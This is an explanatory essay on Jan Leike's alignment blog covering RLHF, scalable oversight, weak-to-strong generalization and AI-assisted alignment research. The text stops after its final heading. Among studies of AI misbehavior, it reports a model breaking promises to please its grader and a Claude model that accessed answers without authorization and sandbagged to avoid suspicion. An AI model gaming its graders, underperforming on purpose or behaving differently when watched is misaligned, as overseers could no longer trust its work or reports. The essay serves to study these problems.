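# Jan Leike's blog "Musings on the Alignment Problem"

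## What is the blog, and what does its author mean by alignment?

"Musings on the Alignment Problem" is a blog about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, started it on the newsletter platform Substack in 2022 while leading alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Leike continued it after moving to a competitor, Anthropic, in 2024. New posts are rare, and Reletter's directory entry *Musings on the Alignment Problem* listed 14 issues in the first half of 2026, all free. The newest was *Alignment is not solved*, from January of that year.

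Leike took a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, Leike then held a short fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked at DeepMind, and moved to OpenAI in 2021. The blog's readers are mostly people who already follow the field. Leike posted links to the early entries on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers and their critics debate. The posts assume some idea of how developers train a language model but contain almost no mathematics. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends the blog because Leike is one of the people who will judge whether the technical problems of alignment have solutions yet. That is a good reason to read it closely, since Leike's opinions can affect what a leading laboratory does.

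### The posts

The 2022 posts set out a single plan. *What is the alignment problem?* defines the terms. A post on AI-assisted human feedback then began a sequence on the approach Leike found most exciting at the time. It argues for recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people judge work they could not judge alone. The next post in the sequence, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, was online by June and proposes building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to advance alignment research. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* followed on September 27. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published on December 5, defends OpenAI's strategy at length and replies to its critics.

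In 2023 Leike wrote about questions the plan had left open. *A proposal for importing society's values* (March 10) discusses how an AI system should answer contested moral questions and suggests that groups of citizens should decide. That summer OpenAI made Leike co-lead of its new Superalignment team. Late in the year he published *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion to the team's paper by Burns, Leike and colleagues on training a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

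Leike has written few posts while at Anthropic. *Two alignment threat models*, *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* and *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* appeared around the start of 2025, and *Alignment is not solved* followed about a year later.

It is not always clear whether Leike is writing for himself or for his employer. The values proposal opens with a disclaimer that its ideas need not reflect his employer's views or plans. The December 2022 post uses "our alignment approach" to mean OpenAI's, and the 2026 post describes Anthropic's internal work in the first person plural, including an informal poll of its alignment managers. The blog therefore contains both personal speculation and an insider's account of company research, and readers have different reasons to doubt each.

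### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nearly every post takes for granted a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first training, a language model can predict text but hasn't been trained to be helpful. So developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% probability, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model by trial and error until its outputs score higher. Because the reward model stands in for the raters, a person doesn't have to read every output during this step.

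Leike helped develop the method at DeepMind and, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, initially thought it was reasonably likely to fail. It worked on Atari games, then on text summaries, then on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Leike reports that training InstructGPT took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. This raised human preference scores as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have. Leike took this as evidence that language models already had abilities that a little training could make available to people.

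A reward model learns what people approve of, so when they approve of the wrong thing, training pushes the language model toward it. The error doesn't show up in the scores.

### Capability and alignment

*What is the alignment problem?* starts from the two things a system needs to perform well, capability and alignment. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it "does the intended task as well as it could." A system that fails at a task therefore lacks capability, alignment or both.

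Leike's examples of misalignment come from everyday life: a company sends marketing emails that nobody asked for, a stranger cuts in line, a computer restarts and loses an unsaved file, an advertisement plays before a music video. All of them are able to do what the affected person wants; the company, for example, could easily not send the emails. Leike adds that most misaligned systems are merely "playing a different game" rather than working against anyone.

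This definition measures a system against its own ability. A weak model that does its best counts as fully aligned, while a much stronger model that gives the same answer may not, so an output that was acceptable last year can become a sign of misalignment once the model has improved. The definition also concerns behavior. It does not require a system to hold values or want anything, and it applies whether or not the task is a good one.

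Showing that an AI system is misaligned is hard in practice because it requires proving that the system could have done a task it did not do, which is hard in general. Leike imagines a customer service representative who fails to answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, which would be a capability problem, or the employer may have forbidden them to give it, which would be an alignment problem. The caller hears the same thing either way and would have to snoop around the call center to find out which it was.

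It is sometimes possible to show that a model could have done better. Leike refers to the 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, which found that Codex produced worse code when the prompt already contained subtle bugs than when it didn't. Lack of skill therefore could not explain the whole difference. But Leike's post doesn't specify how much help a model can get and still count as one that "could" do the task. A model may manage a task with a better prompt, or after a thousand training examples, or never, and the number of its failures that count as misalignment depends on where one draws the line.

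Leike writes that the people and systems in the everyday examples "just decided not to" do what was wanted. A commenter under the post raised a related worry, that lay readers would take this to mean a system of equations is self-aware. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but it doesn't affect the definition, which requires only a gap between what a system can do and what it does.

Leike next sorts intentions into two kinds. Explicit intentions are those a user can put in an instruction, such as a request to summarize a text. The many implicit intentions go without saying, such as that the model should not be abusive, give harmful advice, or make things up. Language models in 2022 violated both kinds, and Leike treated fixing this as a useful test. If researchers could not train those models to avoid obviously bad behavior, their methods were "pretty fundamentally flawed." Success would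 prove much less, because people could still check the models' work.

Leike then poses what he calls the hard problem of alignment: "How do we align systems on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate?" A person who has read a short article can check a summary of it, but cannot check in an afternoon whether a large program contains a carefully hidden flaw. As models improve, people will give them harder tasks, but the range of tasks that an unaided person understands will not grow. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described supervising an agent smarter than oneself and supervising an agent on hard tasks as in some sense equivalent, and preferred to think about the tasks. This is also more practical, because researchers can study hard tasks today, before any superintelligent agent exists.

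Leike says RLHF fails here because the system might try to fool its supervisors in ways they cannot detect. But if raters reward answers that look right and cannot tell them from answers that are right, training will favor convincing answers even if the model has nothing resembling an intention to deceive. A deceptive model would make matters worse by seeking out the places where checking is weakest. Leike argues that the stakes are high in both cases because, once AI systems do hard tasks better than people, there will be strong economic pressure to put them in charge of those tasks.

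### Aligned to whom?

The sharpest objection to the definition also came from a reader of the post, who pointed out that the supposedly misaligned system in each of Leike's examples serves somebody well. The advertisement does what the video platform wants, and the silent representative obeys the employer. On this view, alignment is always alignment to someone, so the first question about a system is whose intentions its makers built it to serve.

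Leike's definition partly accounts for this objection, since he says the intended task is usually "whatever the human wanted the system to do," which already refers to a person. But it doesn't specify which person, and the phrase "the human" makes the choice look settled. When the employer and the caller want different things, we can't say whether the representative is aligned until we specify with whom. The objection also doesn't apply to every case. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, it serves neither the user nor the company that sells it. Such failures are closer to what worries Leike about systems too capable for people to check.

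Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* draws the missing distinction between direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, and social alignment, which is how it affects larger groups and society. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, likewise separates the technical part of alignment from the normative question of which values, if any, developers should encode. Leike's 2022 post deals with direct alignment and the technical part. A company could fully solve the hard problem and still build a system that obeys its owner but harms everyone else.

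Leike later conceded something close to this. In a footnote to *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that if simple training reliably makes a model behave better, it can as easily make it behave worse, and that producing an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude "would be pretty easy." As the techniques improve, more depends on who uses them. The definition is still useful for engineering, where people need to know whether a system does what was asked before they can argue about whether it should. But it cannot serve as a definition of safe or beneficial AI, and in his 2023 proposal on society's values, Leike tried to supply what it leaves out.

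### Superalignment and the move to Anthropic

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, according to the announcement as quoted in an interview with Leike by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more.

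The team's plan was the one from the blog. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the team would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Computing power was central to that argument because an automated researcher would let a company turn hardware directly into progress on alignment. Leike's late-2023 post cites OpenAI's commitment of computing power as an example. The company also funded a $10 million grants program for outside researchers. Even people who welcomed the money had mixed reactions. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

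The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever announced his resignation on May 14, 2024, and on May 17 Leike explained his own in a series of posts on X. *The Breaking Point* (2025) quotes his central complaint, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities until they "finally reached a breaking point." Leike also wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety culture and processes, that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He did not say how much of the promised 20% the team had received. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on X that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before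 the end of May.

The blog's central question stayed the same after Leike moved to Anthropic. His professional page from his Anthropic years, which Longterm Wiki preserves, still gives the hard problem of alignment as the aim of his research and links the phrase to the 2022 post. *Alignment is not solved* calls the same problem unsolved "to this day." His immediate goal also remained an AI system good enough at alignment research to carry the work further. In both 2022 and 2026, he compares work on models that people can still understand to playing on easy mode.

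The evidence and some of the subjects did change. In 2022 Leike argued from InstructGPT and experiments at OpenAI. In 2026 his main evidence was a set of automated tests on Anthropic's Claude models, so he was again reporting on his employer's products, though the post also credits OpenAI and Google with similar improvement. The 2022 posts imagined the AI helper as a restricted system that needed no internet connection, no long-term memory and little independence, whereas the 2026 post describes Claude writing almost all of the team's research code and running routine experiments mostly unaided. Leike also devoted a post to AI control, the idea of building safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned. *Alignment is not solved* drops the earlier four-year deadline and doesn't set a new one.

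After changing employers, Leike became less confident, then more so. Early in 2025, troubled by signs of deception and cheating in models from several companies, Leike wrote a worried internal memo at Anthropic. A year later, Leike reported on the blog being more optimistic than ever. Leike gives technical reasons for these shifts, chiefly the growing use of reinforcement learning and the success of later attempts to correct its effects on the models. Because the technology and the employer changed in the same years, readers can't tell from the posts how much the employer mattered.

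## How could people supervise AI on work they cannot check themselves?

Leike proposes to tackle the hard problem of alignment by giving human raters AI assistants. Someone who can't find the bugs in a long program can often confirm a bug once it's pointed out, so a model trained to point out bugs helps that person judge the program better. Developers can then use the improved judgments as feedback in RLHF. People still decide what counts as good work, while AI does more of the reading and searching needed to make that decision.

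Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed this idea at DeepMind before the blog began, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They called it recursive reward modeling and presented it as a research direction with no guarantee of success. It is one form of scalable oversight. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

### Recursive reward modeling on a long program

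In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) explained a procedure that sorts tasks into levels by how much help people need to evaluate them. He used the example of a model that writes an entire code base.

Level one consists of tasks that a person can judge alone, such as writing a single bug report. The model names a line of code and an input that makes the line go wrong, and the person reads the line to check the claim. Ordinary RLHF on many such reports produces a bug-finding assistant.

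Writing the program is a level-two task. The assistant reads the program first and lists possible bugs. The person checks each one, throws out the false alarms and rates the program based on the real bugs. RLHF on these ratings then trains the model that writes programs.

A program reaches level three when the bug reports become too hard for a person to check. Some bugs show up only under a complicated test, and the test may contain mistakes. A second assistant then looks for those mistakes, and the person uses its findings to judge the test before relying on it to judge the program.

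In general, people train a first agent from their own unaided feedback, then use each agent to help them evaluate the next. Each assistant's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to evaluate, and the chain must not loop back on itself. The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses a program's security, for example, training may make the program either more or less secure.

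Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate. If a bug-finder misses one kind of bug, the program-writer learns that such bugs are acceptable, and it passes the mistake to the next level if it later serves as an assistant. They hoped that several agents checking each other could reduce these errors. If the errors stayed within bounds, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction, because each aligned assistant would help to align the next.

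In the 2023 talk, Leike added that people soon reach a point where it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model might detect that its supervisors cannot check a task, and its behavior on that task could then be anything. Leike did not know how to tell reliably which level a task was on.

### Do critiques make people better judges?

In 2022 Leike's main evidence came from a paper he co-wrote, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticize summaries of short texts. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries and found about 50% more when shown eight model-written critiques than when working unaided.

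People who see more criticisms might accept more bad ones. To test this, the researchers had some writers plant a subtle flaw in their summaries. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers also judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. But the task was easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues cautioned that the benefit might not carry over to harder work. Leike was more encouraged. He thought that if a model below human level could help with a task people already did well, useful assistance must be easier to build than he had expected.

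The same paper tested whether models detect flaws that they don't state. The researchers had a model choose between two answers by two methods. In the first, it picked the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism won. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. The difference in quality between the answers chosen by the two methods is called the discriminator-critique gap.

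The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle, and negative for addition and a reading test. For summaries, it stayed about the same as models grew. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called it surprisingly small but worried that larger models did not close it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into critiques. Human labelers decided what counted as a flaw in a summary, so a flaw that no labeler could recognize would not show up in the gap, even if the model detected it.

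Later work moved to code, which is harder to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique programming answers. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But people can prefer a critique without judging the code any better. In a 2024 talk, Leike described a direct test of their judgment, in which people had to decide whether a program was correct without running it. He called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". People with an AI critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

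Leike reported a clearer result from an experiment on grade-school math. One model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions, another tried to convince it of wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers trained a model for correct answers alone, people became less accurate. The model that wrote easier-to-check solutions was much less capable than ordinary training could have made it. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can't assume people will stay equally good at checking a model's work as it is trained to be right more often.

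### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Recursive reward modeling depends on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike gives examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike looked at the tasks used for InstructGPT and put the gap between labelers' ability to write answers and their ability to evaluate them at roughly the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 times the pretraining compute.

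Leike also gives varied counterexamples, in which checking something is harder than producing it. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that the encrypted file shows a dog. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of bad ones. Reviewers can't safely run code that might be malicious, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw.

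This last case is much closer to the hard problem than the football match is. Spectators have a scoreboard, and the players aren't trying to deceive them about the score. Leike acknowledges that adversarial work may be a lot harder to evaluate. Saunders and colleagues also point to questions that don't break down into simpler ones. Evaluating a climate plan may require answers to complex economic questions, which may depend on forecasts of climate change.

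Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet two independent committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Leike presents this as an incredibly high rate in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

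The figure comes from an experiment by the conference's organizers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reported that they gave 882 submissions to two committees each, without telling the committees. The two disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. But committees that reject most papers will often agree even if they decide at random. The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so the agreement expected by chance is

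0.227² + 0.773² ≈ 0.649, or 64.9%.

The NeurIPS committees therefore beat chance by about 12 percentage points, roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Leike considered the committees' agreement much higher than the 70–80% among OpenAI's own labelers. But if those labelers were choosing between two outputs, chance would give 50%, and they got 40–60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, further than the committees did.

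Leike also cites 94% agreement on the papers selected for talks and spotlights. This figure appears to include all the papers that neither committee selected. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Committees picking 3% of papers at random would also agree on about 94% of them.

Reviewers still did better than guessing. A paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a rejected paper. This supports Leike's more modest claim that a few hours of review produce a meaningful signal. The 2014 experiment found a similar level of disagreement, 25.9%, and *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of reviewing at another conference, ICLR, closely reproduces the 2021 figure in a simulation.

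But two committees can miss the same error, so agreement does not measure accuracy. In some of the disputed cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had overlooked. Supervisors of a capable AI system need to catch that kind of error, and the 77% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers do.

### Costly refutations and hidden knowledge

Critics have described tasks on which a person would fail even with good assistance. One problem is obfuscated arguments, which are false claims that take a great deal of work to refute. Suppose an AI system in a debate claims that a huge number is prime. Its opponent can quickly show with a statistical test that the number is not prime, but may have to produce a divisor to refute the claim. Finding one could take far too long, in which case the dishonest side wins. An assistant trying to warn a human evaluator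 could have the same problem.

Leike replies that the assistant could explain how the statistical test works, and the person could accept its result as sufficient evidence. He concedes that recursive reward modeling won't work well where no such explanation exists. He expects it to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely. The two sides then disagree about how much of that research is like the prime number, which has a test that can be explained, and how much is like a claim that nobody can explain, and neither side has measured this.

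Eliciting latent knowledge is the related problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Leike discusses a hypothetical model that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions. The model designs a drug that an equally capable assistant can't explain either, and human trials would miss side effects that appear very slowly.

Leike replied that people should demand evidence. If a model writes code that relies on an unsupported hunch, the assistant points out the missing support and people throw the code away, whether the hunch was right or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. Leike admitted that people could lose a substantial amount of work that the model could do well. He doubted that the problem was widespread, since his team had struggled to find a clean example of it using the discriminator-critique gap.

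The rule is sensible, but it only works if the assistant reliably reports missing evidence. People also train the assistant, and it may learn to report only the gaps they would have noticed anyway. Developers will also find the rule harder to follow as the discarded work becomes more valuable.

### Models that side with their grader

In 2022 Leike wrote that nobody had convincingly shown language models developing inner misalignment, in which a model learns a goal other than the intended one. A 2026 study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, comes close to showing this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, even against their developers' wishes.

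Normally one can't tell whether a model is following the grader or the developers, because the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

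They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The versions had no safety training, so the rates do not describe a finished product. The strength of the trend also varied across the study's other tests.

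The 9% is good news for Leike's approach, since it suggests that a grader that rewards honesty can get honest behavior. But the same model was mostly dishonest when it believed the grader rewarded something else. If the grader is a person with an AI assistant, and both can be fooled, such a model has an incentive to fool them. Its good behavior under supervision is also weak evidence of how it would act on tasks that nobody can grade.

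### Adding generalization

Scalable oversight stops working where evaluating work is no easier than producing it, and it works less well where data for supervision is scarce or conditions change after deployment. Weak-to-strong generalization is meant to help in these cases. Developers train a strong model on imperfect labels from a weaker supervisor, hoping it will learn the intended concept without the supervisor's mistakes. For example, they might train a model to be truthful on questions that people can answer and rely on it to stay truthful on questions that people can't.

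Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a large model on those labels, and compared it with the small model and with a large model trained on correct labels. One can express the result as the share of the gap that the student closes:

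(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has closed half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. This required an extra training term that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers when they disagree with the weak labels. The student barely improved on its supervisor at reward modeling, which Leike said in the 2024 talk was what he really cared about. He took this result as some evidence that RLHF won't scale once people become the weak supervisors, though he noted that people differ from small models.

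*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists eight ways to use the two methods together.

| Combination | What developers would do |
|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling with generalization | Collect human ratings made with AI help, then train the strongest model on them as a reward model |
| Debate with generalization | Have people judge some debates, then train the strongest model to extend their judgments to new ones |
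| Task decomposition with generalization | Split a task into its smallest parts and supervise those with a weak-to-strong reward model |
| Generalization first | Train a strong model with weak-to-strong methods, then use it in an oversight procedure |
| Oversight first | Train a model with scalable oversight, then apply weak-to-strong methods to it |
| Division of labor | Use oversight where people can evaluate the work, and generalization elsewhere |
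| Generalization as a check | Train with oversight, then test the model with a weak-to-strong reward model |
| Oversight as a check | Train with a weak-to-strong reward model, then have people with AI help look for problems |

The division of labor requires the most trust, because developers would rely on generalization exactly where they can't evaluate the work. Leike calls this a leap of faith and says he is not a fan. A superhuman model would probably recognize when people were taking that leap, which makes this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us." The last two combinations require less trust because each method tests the other. Several of the other combinations use a weak-to-strong reward model to train another model, and Leike's team had not yet studied whether such a reward model stays reliable when used this way.

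Leike had been stricter a year earlier, warning in a December 2022 post that developers who rely on generalization instead of evaluation are "flying blind" because they can't tell when generalization stops working. He made an exception for ordinary reward models, because developers choose the rated outputs at random from the same tasks and can find out how well the model generalizes. In the 2023 post, he accepts weak-to-strong generalization as a supplement, but it may have to reach tasks that people can't rate at all, where his earlier objection still applies.

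Leike also roughly estimated how much each method might contribute toward supervising models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, a target he called an educated guess. Simple weak-to-strong training might contribute a factor of 10, the advantage of evaluation over generation another 10 to 100, and scalable oversight or other techniques the remaining 10 to 100. The weak results on reward modeling put even the first factor of 10 in doubt.

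The post also proposes cross-checking a model's claims in many ways. Its answers should agree with its explanations, its answers to rephrased versions of the same question, the answers of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods, and what researchers find inside the network. A model that passes every check is either truthful or lying very consistently, and each new check makes consistent lying harder. However, a model that has learned a false belief from its training data could pass many of these checks without lying.

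The *LessWrong* post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* also predicts that the best methods will combine the two approaches, but proposes testing them against models that are scheming to do as much damage as possible. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports such tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They also describe an incident from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

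If a model behaves differently depending on who is checking, its behavior on tasks people can grade may not predict its behavior on tasks they can't. In 2022 Leike wanted highly capable systems to always face some chance of supervision, even after deployment. Random checks would make it harder for a model to predict when misbehavior would go undetected, but they help only on tasks where people, with any assistance they have, can recognize a bad answer.

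## Can AI be trusted to do alignment research?

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike proposes building an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to help align more capable systems. He doesn't expect people to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The title borrows a business term for the simplest version of a product that customers will use.

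Leike argues that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may lie outside that fraction. AI can expand the range of problems that can be solved. An AI system doing alignment research wouldn't have to be smarter than the best experts, because machines work faster and can try many ideas in parallel. Leike also thinks people can recognize a good alignment idea more easily than they can invent one, so they could train the system with RLHF and recursive reward modeling. He adds that the field has more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let a company turn computing power into alignment research.

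The most important premise is that people can recognize good ideas, because if they can't tell good alignment research from bad, faster research will only produce more of both.

*Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that an AI that does alignment research should be easier to align than an agent that acts in the world, as a chief executive does. It can be worse than people at most things, and developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of other fields. It doesn't have to report every flaw it knows of, as long as people have another way to find them. It can also be expensive to run, since it doesn't compete for customers with cheaper, less aligned systems. But its research would shape the next generation of AI, which gives a misaligned system a path to power. Leike therefore wants people to discard any of its work they can't rigorously evaluate.

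In 2023 this proposal became the strategy of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Leike told AXRP that the team would hand AI one type of task after another while people concentrated on the rest. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks. If human time is the only limit and automated tasks use none of it, automating a share *p* of the work multiplies output by 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few percent of tasks, which are likely to include the ones people find hardest to judge.

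### The best of a million ideas

Leike asks what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 alignment ideas from a future AI would look like. He doesn't work out an answer, but a simple model gives one.

Suppose the quality *q* of an idea follows a standard normal distribution, so an average idea has a quality of 0. A judge gives it the rating *r* = *q* + *e*, where the error *e* follows the same distribution and is independent of *q*. A perfect judge would pick the idea with the highest *q*, which averages about 2.5 among 100 ideas and 4.9 among a million. The imperfect judge picks the idea with the highest *r*. Ratings have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest rating averages about 3.5 among 100 ideas and 6.9 among a million. On average, half of that rating is quality and half is error, so the chosen idea has an expected quality of about 1.8 among 100 ideas and 3.4 among a million.

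A judge whose errors are as large as the differences between ideas still gains a lot from the search, since only about one idea in 3,400 reaches a quality of 3.4. But better judgment can help more than extra ideas. If the errors have standard deviation *s*, the expected quality is the perfect judge's result divided by √(1 + *s*²). With *s* = 3, the winner among a million ideas averages only 1.5, which is less than the first judge gets from 100 ideas.

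Deliberate deception breaks this result because the errors are no longer independent of quality. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a trap, with a quality of −3 but a rating of 8. A set of 100 ideas has about a 10% chance of containing at least one trap, and the winner's expected quality falls from 1.8 to 1.3. A million ideas contain about 1,000 traps, and other ideas almost never get a rating of 8, so the judge picks a trap more than 99% of the time. A larger search therefore makes the outcome worse. As with RLHF, this can happen without the model intending it.

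### Replies on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Paul Christiano, who had worked with Leike on RLHF, wrote the first long reply. He said that weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant part of his optimism, but he still saw many ways for delegation to fail. AI might become good at causing trouble before it became good at alignment, and some research takes many steps that can't happen in parallel. People who had done little alignment research might not know what progress looks like. Christiano considered getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly.

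John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Leike had ignored the main problem, which is that choosing proposals that look promising also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Wentworth argued that only a small fraction of the documents that look like good alignment proposals are good, because being good is an extra, complicated requirement. Thomas Kwa supposed, for illustration, that 2^200 possible texts would convince a reviewer and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picks a convincing text at random will then almost never pick a correct one. It would need some other way to select for truth.

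Christiano objected that the same count applies to human authors, who do sometimes write good proposals. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own reasoning and so have grounds to trust it. Christiano conceded that when the review is short, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work, but he expected good work to be easier in a long review with informed critics.

Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones. He thought people were unlikely to reliably avoid accepting bad proposals on their own, but was fairly optimistic that they could with AI assistance. He also noted that rejecting good proposals does little harm, since more computing power can produce more of them. A very strict judge is therefore acceptable, as long as it also rejects bad proposals that look good.

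He added that if nobody can evaluate alignment proposals, human researchers have a problem too, because they couldn't persuade anyone to adopt a correct solution. A commenter replied that people could still trust an author with a good record, and that human authors aren't optimizing for a reviewer's score. Leike called this "a fair point." He repeated the argument in December 2022 without this qualification.

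Wei Dai, known for early work on digital currency, worried that people would be too easily convinced. As an example, he guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. Christiano replied that recognizing a good cipher is still easier than creating one. Both can be right, but Dai's example suggests that people may need years of research before they can judge well. Leike was less hopeful about AI help with philosophy, where a persuasive manifesto can be very hard to refute, but he doubted that preventing the worst outcomes requires solving many new philosophical problems.

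Another worry was that AI would automate capabilities research first. Leike had raised it himself, noting that alignment researchers spend most of their time on ordinary machine learning work. Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would start to drive its own progress before it sped up alignment research. Leike answered that companies will automate machine learning research anyway, and that they can then move computing power to alignment whenever their methods fall short. He argued that this is easier than persuading colleagues to stop exciting work. It only helps if the company moves the computing power, and Leike's team at OpenAI later struggled to get it.

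Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, held that any AI able to do good alignment research would already be dangerous. They argued that the research requires general skill at planning toward goals, and that a system with that skill would also find ways to gain power. Leike replied that much weaker systems could help. He imagined an AI that proves theorems and a simple program that checks the proofs, so that people never have to trust the AI. The example shows that an AI can be useful without being dangerous, but most alignment research has no such checker.

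### Carlsmith's version

Zvi Mowshowitz worried that Superalignment might make the hard parts of the problem harder, and his concern applies to any plan in which an AI helps design its successor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) adopted Leike's term but set a higher bar, requiring a system that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argued that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that people are too slow and too few to do it. He thought failure was plausible but saw many ways to improve the odds. He hoped that automating empirical research, where experiments provide feedback, would help people automate conceptual research safely.

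One critic on LessWrong questioned whether the two kinds of research can be separated so neatly, because experimenters often rely on a wrong assumption about what they are measuring, and noticing the mistake takes conceptual insight. Another asked what people would still do after the milestone. If people are still needed, a company can't quickly turn large amounts of computing power into research. If they aren't, the AI must also judge whether the overall plan makes sense, which means people have handed over much more than routine work.

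### The case for optimism in January 2026

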